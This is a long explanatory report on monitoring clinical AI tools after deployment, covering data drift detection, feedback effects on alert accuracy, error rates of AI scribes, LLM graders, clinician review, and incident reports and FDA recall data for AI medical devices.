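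The monitoring was weakest for patients with dark skin. Only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from patients with the two darkest skin types, and one of those lesions was a skin cancer. Staff had not recorded skin type for 63% of the version A lesions at Birmingham. Over 15 months, the program collected too little data to tell whether DERM misses more cancers in patients with dark skin.

### When the data change

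Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to detect problems from the algorithm's inputs and scores alone. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the patients change but the relationship between signs and disease stays the same, for example when a hospital starts treating more older people. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the relationship between signs and disease changes, for example after a change in clinical practice.

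In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested methods for detecting data drift on 239,235 past chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system near Toronto. The records covered the arrival of COVID-19, when the patient population clearly changed. The algorithm's average AUROC across the 14 conditions it looked for stayed about the same, but a method that compared recent images and outputs with older ones detected the change after a delay.

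It isn't obvious how a hospital should respond to such an alarm. Kore and colleagues argue that a hospital can use it to decide when to run a new accuracy test, which is useful if outcomes are slow or costly to collect. But if accuracy really was stable, the alarm would have led to a lot of unnecessary chart reading. On the other hand, an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them, and when the team simulated changes in the mix of patients, the scores for single conditions moved more than the averages. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* also examines what has changed when the signals disagree and what action that justifies.

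The methods were also inconsistent. In the simulations, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but the increase in patients over 65 had to reach 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Detection required large samples. The method never detected an increase in the share of men with samples of 500 images, and with 4,000 it did so only once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

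Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient will die in the hospital within two weeks. They simulated live use of the model with records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their detector, which did not need data on patient outcomes, picked up changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After these changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases, so the alarm would have been worth investigating. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

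The detector found no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020 when the team used 14-day windows. A short window catches brief changes that a long one averages away, but it contains fewer patients, so small changes are harder to distinguish from chance.

Subasri and colleagues then retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. They report that this increased the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model alone. That is hard to believe, because an increase of 0.44 would take a model from guessing (0.5) to near perfection (0.94), and the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main disease groups. The figure may be a misprint or measure something else, and it isn't a good reason for a hospital to automate retraining.

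Calibration can deteriorate while the AUROC stays the same. El Arab and colleagues report that Chi and colleagues (2022) found this pattern and linked it to changes in the patients, in how common the outcome was, and in how the inputs related to the outcome. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 patients, but better treatment has cut the number to 50. The predicted risks are now twice as high as they should be on average, and a rule that sends a specialist to every patient above 15% will select far too many patients. A monthly comparison of predicted and actual deaths would reveal this, and the hospital could often correct it by rescaling the risks without retraining the whole model.

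### When treatment makes a good alert look bad

An alert that works changes the outcomes that analysts use to judge it. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, so its true PPV is 30%. Staff respond to the alert and prevent 15 of those 30 cases. The hospital's records then show only 15 cases among the 100 flagged patients, so the measured PPV is 15%, although the model hasn't changed.

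Measured sensitivity also drops when staff prevent deterioration in patients the alert flagged. If the alert correctly flags 30 patients who would deteriorate without treatment and misses another ten, its true sensitivity is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If staff prevent deterioration in 15 of the flagged patients, the records show 15 out of 25, or 60%. An alert can also appear more accurate than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts the cultures and antibiotics that count toward the definition of sepsis.

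Retraining on these records can harm patients. The new version assigns patients like the 100 a 15% risk, because the records don't show what would have happened without treatment. If the alert threshold is 20%, the new version stops flagging them. Staff no longer give the extra care, and 30 patients deteriorate instead of 15. Later retraining would reflect the higher rate and such patients would be flagged again, but only after many of them had been harmed.

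According to El Arab and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed that this feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse, and that monitoring designed to account for it can avoid harmful retraining. The Toronto results can't show whether automatic retraining is safe, because no staff acted on the simulated predictions. Subasri and colleagues themselves list feedback loops among the risks of repeated updating.

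A hospital can measure the true PPV most reliably by hiding the alert for a random share of flagged patients, as Stanford's software can do, and counting how many deteriorate under ordinary care. But to detect a fall in PPV from 30% to 20%, it would have to withhold about 150 alerts. If the alert prevents 15 cases per 100 flagged patients, about 22 patients would deteriorate who would have been fine with the alert. This is hard to justify once there is good evidence that an alert works, but easier for a new alert whose benefit nobody has shown.

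Another method looks at patients whose alerts staff ignored. These patients got ordinary care, so their outcomes show roughly what would have happened without the alert. But staff tend to ignore alerts for patients who look well, so analysts have to give more weight to the few patients in this group who looked ill. The method fails if staff respond to every alert for a patient who looks seriously ill, because the group then includes no such patients. It also fails if staff decide which alerts to ignore using something that isn't in the record, such as a patient's gray complexion.

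Reviewers can also read the chart up to the moment of the alert and judge whether the patient needed attention, without seeing what happened next. This avoids denying anyone the alert, but it takes time and clinicians will disagree. It is probably the best choice for most hospitals. Reviewing 20 alerts a month won't detect a small decline, but it can show whether a fall in measured PPV comes from better treatment or from a model that now flags the wrong people, which a hospital should know before retraining the model.

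### Platforms and registries

A hospital with dozens of algorithms can't check each one by hand. Vanderbilt University's medical center has designed a shared system called the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the search for side effects after a drug is on the market. Salwei and colleagues (2025) designed the system around its future users. According to El Arab and colleagues, it covers an algorithm's performance, how staff use it, patients' outcomes and fairness, and gives staff a way to get expert advice. It therefore covers nearly all the signals in the table above. But the study is about design, so it can't show whether the system catches faults that Vanderbilt would otherwise have missed.

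Researchers in Stanford's radiology department have tried to monitor each case as it arrives instead of waiting for monthly averages. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) ran a group of separate models on the same head scans as a commercial tool. If most of the models agree with the tool, the radiologist can have more confidence in its answer. If they disagree, the radiologist should look at the scan more closely. The method, which the team tested on 2,919 scans, doesn't require outcomes or access to the commercial tool's internal workings. Its main weakness is that models trained on similar images can all make the same mistake, so the tool may be wrong even when they agree with it.

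According to Awais and Rehman, the American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI that tracks how imaging algorithms perform in practice, and a recognition program for departments that includes monitoring. In principle, comparing hospitals through a registry can help identify why an algorithm's performance changed. A rise in false alarms at one hospital probably has a local cause, such as a new scanner, but a rise at 50 hospitals in the same week is more likely to come from the developer's latest update. A registry can also collect 470 reviewed alerts far sooner than a hospital with three a week. For this to work, the hospitals have to define a correct alert in the same way and record which version of the algorithm they were running.

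Hospitals might also be able to monitor tools jointly while each keeps its own patients' records, an approach called federated monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, retrospective audits and incident reports. The study tests in simulation whether a federated service is feasible for radiology AI, but a simulation can't show whether the service would catch faults in real use.

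### After an alarm, and who can switch a tool off

An alarm only shows that something has changed. The quickest way to find the cause is to start with the easiest checks: whether the software is running, whether any inputs are missing, and whether the developer, laboratory or scanner technicians changed anything that week. If none of that explains the alarm, clinicians have to read a sample of recent alerts. Awais and Rehman suggest that radiology departments concentrate on cases where the radiologist overrode the software, known misses and alerts with serious consequences. Such a sample is good for finding causes, but it exaggerates the error rate, so it can't replace a random sample.

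At Mayo, software sorts tickets by severity. IT staff then look for the cause, and the person who reported the problem is told when it is fixed. Mayo had built the three faulty algorithms itself. The team repaired the routing for one, retired another and restricted the third to images it could handle. A hospital that bought its software can usually restrict it or stop using it, but may have to wait for the vendor to repair it.

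Someone also needs the authority to act without waiting for the next committee meeting. Awais and Rehman recommend that each hospital name the person responsible for a tool locally, the people who review its performance, and whoever can pause or withdraw it. For a small department, they suggest starting with a radiologist, someone from IT, a medical physicist, a safety lead and a contact at the vendor. It makes sense to agree before go-live which alarms justify an immediate pause and what evidence would allow a restart. Staff also need a fallback. When Mayo's artery algorithm failed, specialists could still do the work by hand, but it took them more than twice as long.

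In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert, a decision Finlayson, Singh and colleagues described in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients, and the alert was firing for the wrong reasons. Fever had become a common sign of viral infection, so it no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had in the data used to build the model. This was concept drift rather than a software fault. The hospital's governance committee, which had the authority to deactivate the alert, did so more than a year before the Michigan team published its test of the model.

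## Reviews of text written by generative tools

A hospital can count a sepsis alert's mistakes once it knows which patients developed sepsis, but there is no such outcome for judging a note that software drafts from the audio of a consultation. If a patient talks about a rash, new blood-pressure tablets and a recent divorce, one doctor might want the divorce in the note because it explains the patient's poor sleep, while another might leave it out, and both notes could be good.

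Notes written by clinicians are a poor reference for judging generated ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. By the team's strict standard, every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, with about 11 such differences per note in one collection and seven in the other.

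Generated text can include something that nobody said (a hallucination) or leave out something important. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader can question an invented diagnosis but may not notice that an allergy is missing. Language models also usually choose words partly at random, so the wording varies between runs, and one good note doesn't prove that the next one from the same recording will be good.

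The tool itself can also change. Companies that sell these note-writing tools, known as AI scribes, often build them on another company's language model, and either company can update its part. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes and could not get a version number for any of them. Without version numbers, a hospital can't tell when an update has made its earlier tests out of date, so it has to repeat them on a schedule.

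In *From principles to practice*, Liu, Chen and Ko (2026) argue that generated text needs different controls from a risk score. They want hospitals to record the versions of the model and its prompt (the standing instructions for what to write), link statements to their sources where feasible, and specify when the tool must decline to answer. Their hospital, Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, has used a generative tool on dialysis rounds since April 2024 without prospective clinical validation.

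### Running test cases

Running recorded or scripted consultations through the tool is the safest way to start, because no patient is at risk. Several products can also be tested on the same recording. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven scribes this way on eight scenarios and had doctors rate how serious each error was. Most errors were omissions.

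Another team had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the same five recorded visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored the human notes higher for every visit, according to RT Magazine's *ai scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. TechTarget reports that the recordings included background noise, speech muffled by masks and non-native English speakers. These are useful conditions to test, but five visits can't represent a whole clinic. The clinicians may also have written better notes than usual because they had no other patients waiting.

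Fox and Markham's team tested three AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, which produced 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of other model runs tried to refute each one. After this check, 31.3% of notes had at least one confirmed error. The scribes had no access to patient records, which could have supplied the correct identities and dates where the scribes invented them. When the team excluded those errors, the share fell to 24.8%.

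Some of the errors were dangerous. One note gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Two of the products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

The error rate depended heavily on the reviewers' instructions. When the team told the models to be lenient about what counted as an error, the share of suspected errors they confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A vendor's claim that 5% of its notes contain errors therefore means little unless the hospital knows what standard was used, and a hospital comparing two products needs to use the same reviewers and written rules for both.

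Human checks gave only limited support for the panel's decisions. A physician on the team reviewed a sample and upheld 20 of the 21 errors the panel had confirmed, but also judged all nine it had rejected to be genuine. An outside clinician accepted all 16 items in a second sample, including four that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree when asked to check a flagged error.

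### Scoring notes against a rubric

A rubric is a list of qualities or facts that a reviewer scores. Many studies use a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which rates qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization. To check reliability, two people usually score the same notes. In one study that Fox and Markham's team cite, two sets of ratings of 220 emergency-department notes had a correlation of only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A hospital that relied on one rater per note would get scores that depended more on who the rater was than on the quality of the note.

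Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, describe a more precise method, in which a clinician writes a separate rubric for each consultation. Each item has a weight, and a language model scores how well the note satisfies it, from 0 to 1. The overall score is

score = 100 × (sum of weight × item score) ÷ (sum of weights).

A rubric might give a weight of 5 to recording a new drug dose, 3 to the follow-up plan and 2 to not repeating old history. A note that records the dose correctly, gets half of the plan right and repeats no old history would score 100 × (5 + 1.5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 85%.

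To check a rubric, its author picked the best and worst of three to five notes on the same consultation. The model then scored each note three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The accepted rubrics separated the best and worst notes by a median of 83%, partly because the team had discarded the rubrics that couldn't separate them.

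Repeated scoring of the same note usually gave the same result, but rankings based on different clinicians' rubrics agreed less. Using two clinicians' rubrics to rank the same ten notes gave a median agreement (Kendall's tau) of 0.38 to 0.57 across seven rounds of testing. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 70% to 80% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. A small difference between two tools may therefore only reflect who wrote the rubric.

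### Sampling notes from real visits

UC Davis Health also asked doctors to review drafts from their own visits, because test cases can't show what happens in a hospital's own clinics. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in July and August 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians reviewed 356 of these notes and rated, from 0 to 5, the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

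| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes where the error was serious (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained a serious error, such as a wrong dose in the plan or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained such an error before doctors reviewed them.

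The omission figure is probably too low. The doctors relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and a doctor who has forgotten a detail won't notice that it is missing. They were also volunteers, and each judgment came from one person. A second reviewer could compare some of the notes with recordings, which would be slower but would show how much the doctors missed.

Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds, but detecting a change requires many reviewed notes. If an update doubled the rate of serious errors from 5% to 10%, a hospital would need to review about 435 notes from before the update and 435 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

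### Tracking edits and user feedback

Software can count how many words doctors change in every draft without creating extra work. At UC Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, with individual doctors' averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They made no changes to 15% of the 960 notes that had data.

These counts are hard to interpret. An unedited note may be excellent, or the doctor may not have read it. Heavy editing may only reflect the doctor's taste. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of words, compared with 8% for the family doctors, yet they gave a perfect quality score to all 26 drafts they reviewed. A sudden change in how much one doctor edits is more informative than the usual amount, because it could mean that the tool has changed or that the doctor has stopped checking the drafts.

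User feedback picks up problems that a rubric doesn't cover, such as a recording that won't stop. It can't provide an error rate, because people report only the errors they notice and have time to describe.

### Using a second model as grader

Hospitals that produce thousands of notes a week can't have people review them all, so some use another language model to compare each note with its transcript. Fox and Markham's team tested whether these graders work. The team started with notes that matched their transcripts and made 500 flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of a grader then scored the originals and the flawed copies.

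The graders scored the flawed note below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs (counting ties as half) when the flaw was an added or altered statement. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Yet they gave the same verdict on the same note 93% of the time, so consistent verdicts are not enough to show that a grader is reliable.

Rewording the instructions and taking several votes didn't solve the problem. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

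If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, as at UC Davis, the more sensitive version would flag 66 of them and miss 114. It would also flag 51 complete notes. More than half of its flags would be correct, so they could help choose notes for human review, but a hospital couldn't treat an unflagged note as complete. The team also found that the flagging thresholds had to be reset for real scribe notes, so a hospital should test a grader on its own notes with known errors.

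Fox and colleagues run a commercial evaluation service and may benefit from showing that ordinary graders fail. However, they also tested their own service's grader, and it did almost no better than guessing on omissions (52%). Their result suggests the case-specific rubrics are safer when they name particular facts. A grader can look for a specific fact when an item says "records the new dose", but not when it says "is complete".

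### An assistant tested with several methods at once

Canvas Medical, which sells an EHR, combined most of these methods to test its own assistant, Hyperscribe (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*). Hyperscribe listens to a visit and turns it into chart entries, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Canvas paid for the study and its staff led it, so this is a developer's test rather than a hospital's.

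The team built 823 test cases, 736 of them from real visits by 168 patients and the rest invented. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each case. Canvas ran seven versions of the assistant on every case, and each version produced ten notes per case to allow for variation between runs.

| Main change in each version | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 84.0% | 54.2% |
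| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate detection for each section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Almost all of the improvement came when Canvas switched to newer models from its suppliers. The company's own changes to prompts and data structure barely changed the median score. A supplier's update could presumably lower the scores just as abruptly. Rerunning all the cases, at about $3,600 per version, would reveal such a drop before release.

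Canvas also analyzed 107 comments from clinicians who used the assistant in real visits between September and December 2025. The most common complaint, made in 42 comments, was missing or inadequate chart entries, especially treatment plans that were too short. Canvas changed how the software detects instructions in speech and let users customize the prompts. Complaints about short plans almost stopped after a release in November.

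Eight comments described words attributed to the wrong person, such as a father's psychiatric history recorded as the patient's. The team rewrote the prompt to distinguish between speakers and switched speech-recognition services. Such comments then fell to two. The share of all comments reporting errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December.

That trend is encouraging but weak evidence. It rests on only about 36 comments a month, all from early adopters, and users may stop reporting a fault they have learned to work around. Canvas attributes the trend to its own fixes, but similar changes barely affected the median score in the experiments. If the live product also received newer language models during those months, they may explain much of the trend.

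Technical monitoring covered speed and failures. The assistant took a median of 8.1 seconds to process each stretch of audio. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to produce a note had at least one software error, usually because a model returned data in the wrong format. Automatic retries fixed most of these, so 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded.

A completed note can still be wrong, and Shah and colleagues give no rate of clinical errors per note. A score of 95% could mean that a note left out a trivial detail or a drug dose. They mention "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a problem that needed longer investigation. Putting one patient's information in another's chart would be among the worst errors such a tool could make, but they don't report how often this happened or whether Canvas fixed it.

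### What trials of note-writing tools have measured

The largest effects that vendors advertise are savings in doctors' time, which randomized trials have now tested. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a scribe called Nabla, or work as usual for two months. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% in the Nabla group compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% in the DAX group, which could easily be due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per scribed note could be larger.

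The researchers measured errors much less thoroughly than time. Doctors reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. They also reported one mild adverse event. The researchers did not audit the notes, so the trial can't show whether scribes make more or fewer errors than doctors writing their own notes.

A second randomized trial gave groups of clinicians an AI scribe at staggered times. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day without loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that a study at several sites found a smaller saving of 13.4 minutes of EHR time per eight hours of scheduled patient care. For a doctor who sees 20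 patients in those eight hours, an extra 40 seconds checking each note would cancel the saving.

### Drafted messages and chart summaries

Many EHRs also draft replies to patients' messages. At a large New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the prompts. The software wrote a draft for every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply, so staff had many unnecessary drafts to look at.

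Usage figures don't show whether the drafts were right. Dartmouth researchers compared drafts with physicians' real replies, using 146,000 conversations with about 10,000 patients. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The team also developed a method that reduced editing by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026). Physicians' real replies are a convenient but imperfect standard, since they may be hurried or incomplete.

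Chart summaries did better in one test on simulated primary care records. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians. In one AI summary, the reason given for increasing a diabetes drug was worsening blood sugar, but the dose was increased because the patient had tolerated the lower one. This error is plausible and hard to catch without opening the full record.

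### Whether a clinician's signature is enough

Hospitals usually rely on the clinician who signs a note or sends a message to catch the remaining errors. The most direct evidence on how well this works comes from an experiment cited by Fox and Markham's team, in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and omissions were no harder to find than other mistakes.

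Human review has had more encouraging results with older speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of the field, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in those notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are often easier to see, though, because a wrong word tends to make the sentence nonsensical. In a Dutch cardiology clinic, an AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, which any reader would notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes how the same scribe once added advice to continue chemotherapy, which a tired doctor could miss because the sentence reads normally.

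*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reports a survey in which clinicians who used generative tools said that they verified about 70% of the text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. Some may have sensibly concentrated on the risky passages, but the survey results don't distinguish them from people who had become careless.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The radiologists were rating images, so the figures may not apply to written notes, but fluent text would probably mislead reviewers just as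 easily.

The number of serious errors that remain in the record depends on how many the reviewers catch. If 53 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, reviewers who catch a third of them leave about 35 in the record, while reviewers who catch 90% leave about five. A hospital can estimate how many its own reviewers catch by planting errors in practice drafts during training. It should also keep the original draft with the signed note, because without the draft nobody can later tell whether the software or the doctor introduced a mistake. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that no standard audit trail exists for generated notes.

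### When lighter review makes sense

Few tools would save time if someone had to compare every draft with the recording line by line. Most of the errors at UC Davis were mild or moderate, and clinicians also make mistakes in their own notes and summaries. Checking every sentence with equal effort would take attention away from the ones that can harm someone. Liu and colleagues also want human review to match the risk.

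A hospital could reasonably check only a sample of appointment letters or reminders if the software fills in dates and names from the record. It could also accept a quick read of a draft that only a clinician will see, if the draft can't trigger orders or be added to the record automatically.

The type of document does not reliably indicate risk, however. The advice to continue chemotherapy appeared in a routine cardiology note, and a friendly reply to a patient can contain a wrong dose. In the test of three scribes, the largest group of errors involved allergies and medication. It is safer to sort by content, with a clinician checking every drug, dose, allergy, diagnosis and follow-up instruction against the record or their own knowledge of the visit, and reading the rest at normal speed.

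## Incident reports and outside audits

Some wrong doses and invented allergies get past the clinician who signs the note. Anyone who notices later can file an incident report, a short form about something that harmed a patient or nearly did. People outside the hospital often depend on these reports to learn about a faulty algorithm, but few problems are reported.

### From the ward to the FDA

When a doctor reports that image-reading software missed a bleed, the hospital's patient safety staff classify the report and decide whether to investigate. They may share it with a state agency or with a patient safety organization that collects reports from many hospitals. They may also tell the manufacturer. If the software is a medical device, the manufacturer must report related deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, along with malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened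 again. It usually has 30 days, or five if the danger calls for urgent action. Hospitals have some reporting duties too, and anyone can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Hospitals fail to record many of the events that harm patients. Federal inspectors identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018, then asked the hospitals what their own systems had recorded. The hospitals replied about 266 events, and their systems had missed 49% of them, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Staff often hadn't thought of the missed events as harm, as HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains, and hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report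 15 of the 94 recorded events to an outside body, but they reported five, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

Those figures cover harm of every kind. An algorithm's mistakes are probably harder to spot than most, especially when an alert never arrives. The newsletter that includes the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) also describes a nurse whose pager had stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms. The nurse tested the other pagers on the unit, and none worked. The whole hospital had the same fault, but no other unit had noticed.

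The Pennsylvania agency searched a limited sample of its hospitals' incident reports for mentions of AI. Most of the reports it found described AI catching a problem, such as a finding on a scan that a person had missed. Very few described AI as a cause. The agency warns that staff may not know a product contains AI, or may not mention it in the report. A doctor who follows a slightly wrong recommendation may not discover the error until much later, if at all.

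There may be no way to report even a well-described problem to the FDA, because many EHR alerts and note-writing tools aren't regulated devices. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, now accepts reports about any AI tool used in patient care. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% (about 11 people) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, and people who had seen errors may have been more likely to answer. The 35% who weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output are more worrying, because many of these people are responsible for finding such problems.

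### What the FDA's reports contain

In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney published an analysis of MAUDE reports from January 2015 to October 2021. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covered reports from 2010 to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices and found reports for only 36. The three sets of reports overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

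| Analysis | Reports | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie University | 266 | 238 | 25 | 1 |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | 857 | 84 | 2 |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 489 | 458 | 30 | 1 |

(Two of the Macquarie reports fall outside these categories, and one of them also describes a death.)

Most of the reports concern a few products. One mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 Macquarie reports, many of them about mechanical faults such as an arm that moved without a command. In Babic's data, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-sugar monitor account for 63% of the reports. The four largest product groups in Babic and colleagues' table add up to 82%, so their statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98% can't be right.

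The categories are unreliable too. Both deaths in Babic's data involved users of the blood-sugar monitor, but neither description linked the death to the device. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software.

The reports often contain too little information to answer such questions. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. In 73%, it was unclear whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

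Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 Macquarie reports, while hospitals and other care facilities filed only 11. The database therefore mostly reflects what manufacturers heard about and decided they had to report.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

In a recall, the manufacturer acts on a problem with a product by correcting or removing it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost function caused 44.

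About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Part of that difference could be because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But after accounting for how long each device had been on the market, Lee and colleagues estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two. The first year seems to be the riskiest, which is a problem for hospitals that buy a product soon after clearance.

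Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). That estimate adjusts for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product includes hardware. This omission matters because *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

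Ren and colleagues found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. The gap shrank once their model accounted for hardware and other features. For an otherwise typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. A missing study is still a good reason for a governance committee to ask questions, but it is weaker evidence that better testing would have prevented the recalls.

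### Problems that accuracy figures miss

Incident reports are most useful for finding problems outside the algorithm itself. The Macquarie researchers classed 82% of their reports as problems with getting data into the device, but most of these came from the mammography machine, so the percentage is weak evidence about AI in general. Only 25 reports mainly concerned an algorithm's wrong result. Even if none of those involved the mammography machine, they would make up only about 30% of the 82 reports that didn't involve it, so most of those 82 mainly concerned other problems.

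Mistakes in using a device caused only 18 of the 266 events, but 10 of those 18 (56%) harmed a patient, compared with 13% of the events that began with a fault in the device. In one case, someone planning radiation treatment from home on a small laptop screen moved the target area with an accidental click. A colleague's review missed the change, and the first treatment hit the wrong place, an error that the algorithm's AUROC would not have predicted.

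Ren and colleagues also found that usage problems had been reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other kind of problem. They conclude that usage problems were the most common trigger for recalls, but their data don't show this. They recorded whether anyone had ever reported the problem for a device, not why the manufacturer recalled it.

In one of the Pennsylvania reports, software correctly predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff couldn't get there before the patient fell. An accuracy test would count that prediction as a success. At another facility, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were late to spot an urgent finding. A silent trial that counted alerts per shift might have given some warning.

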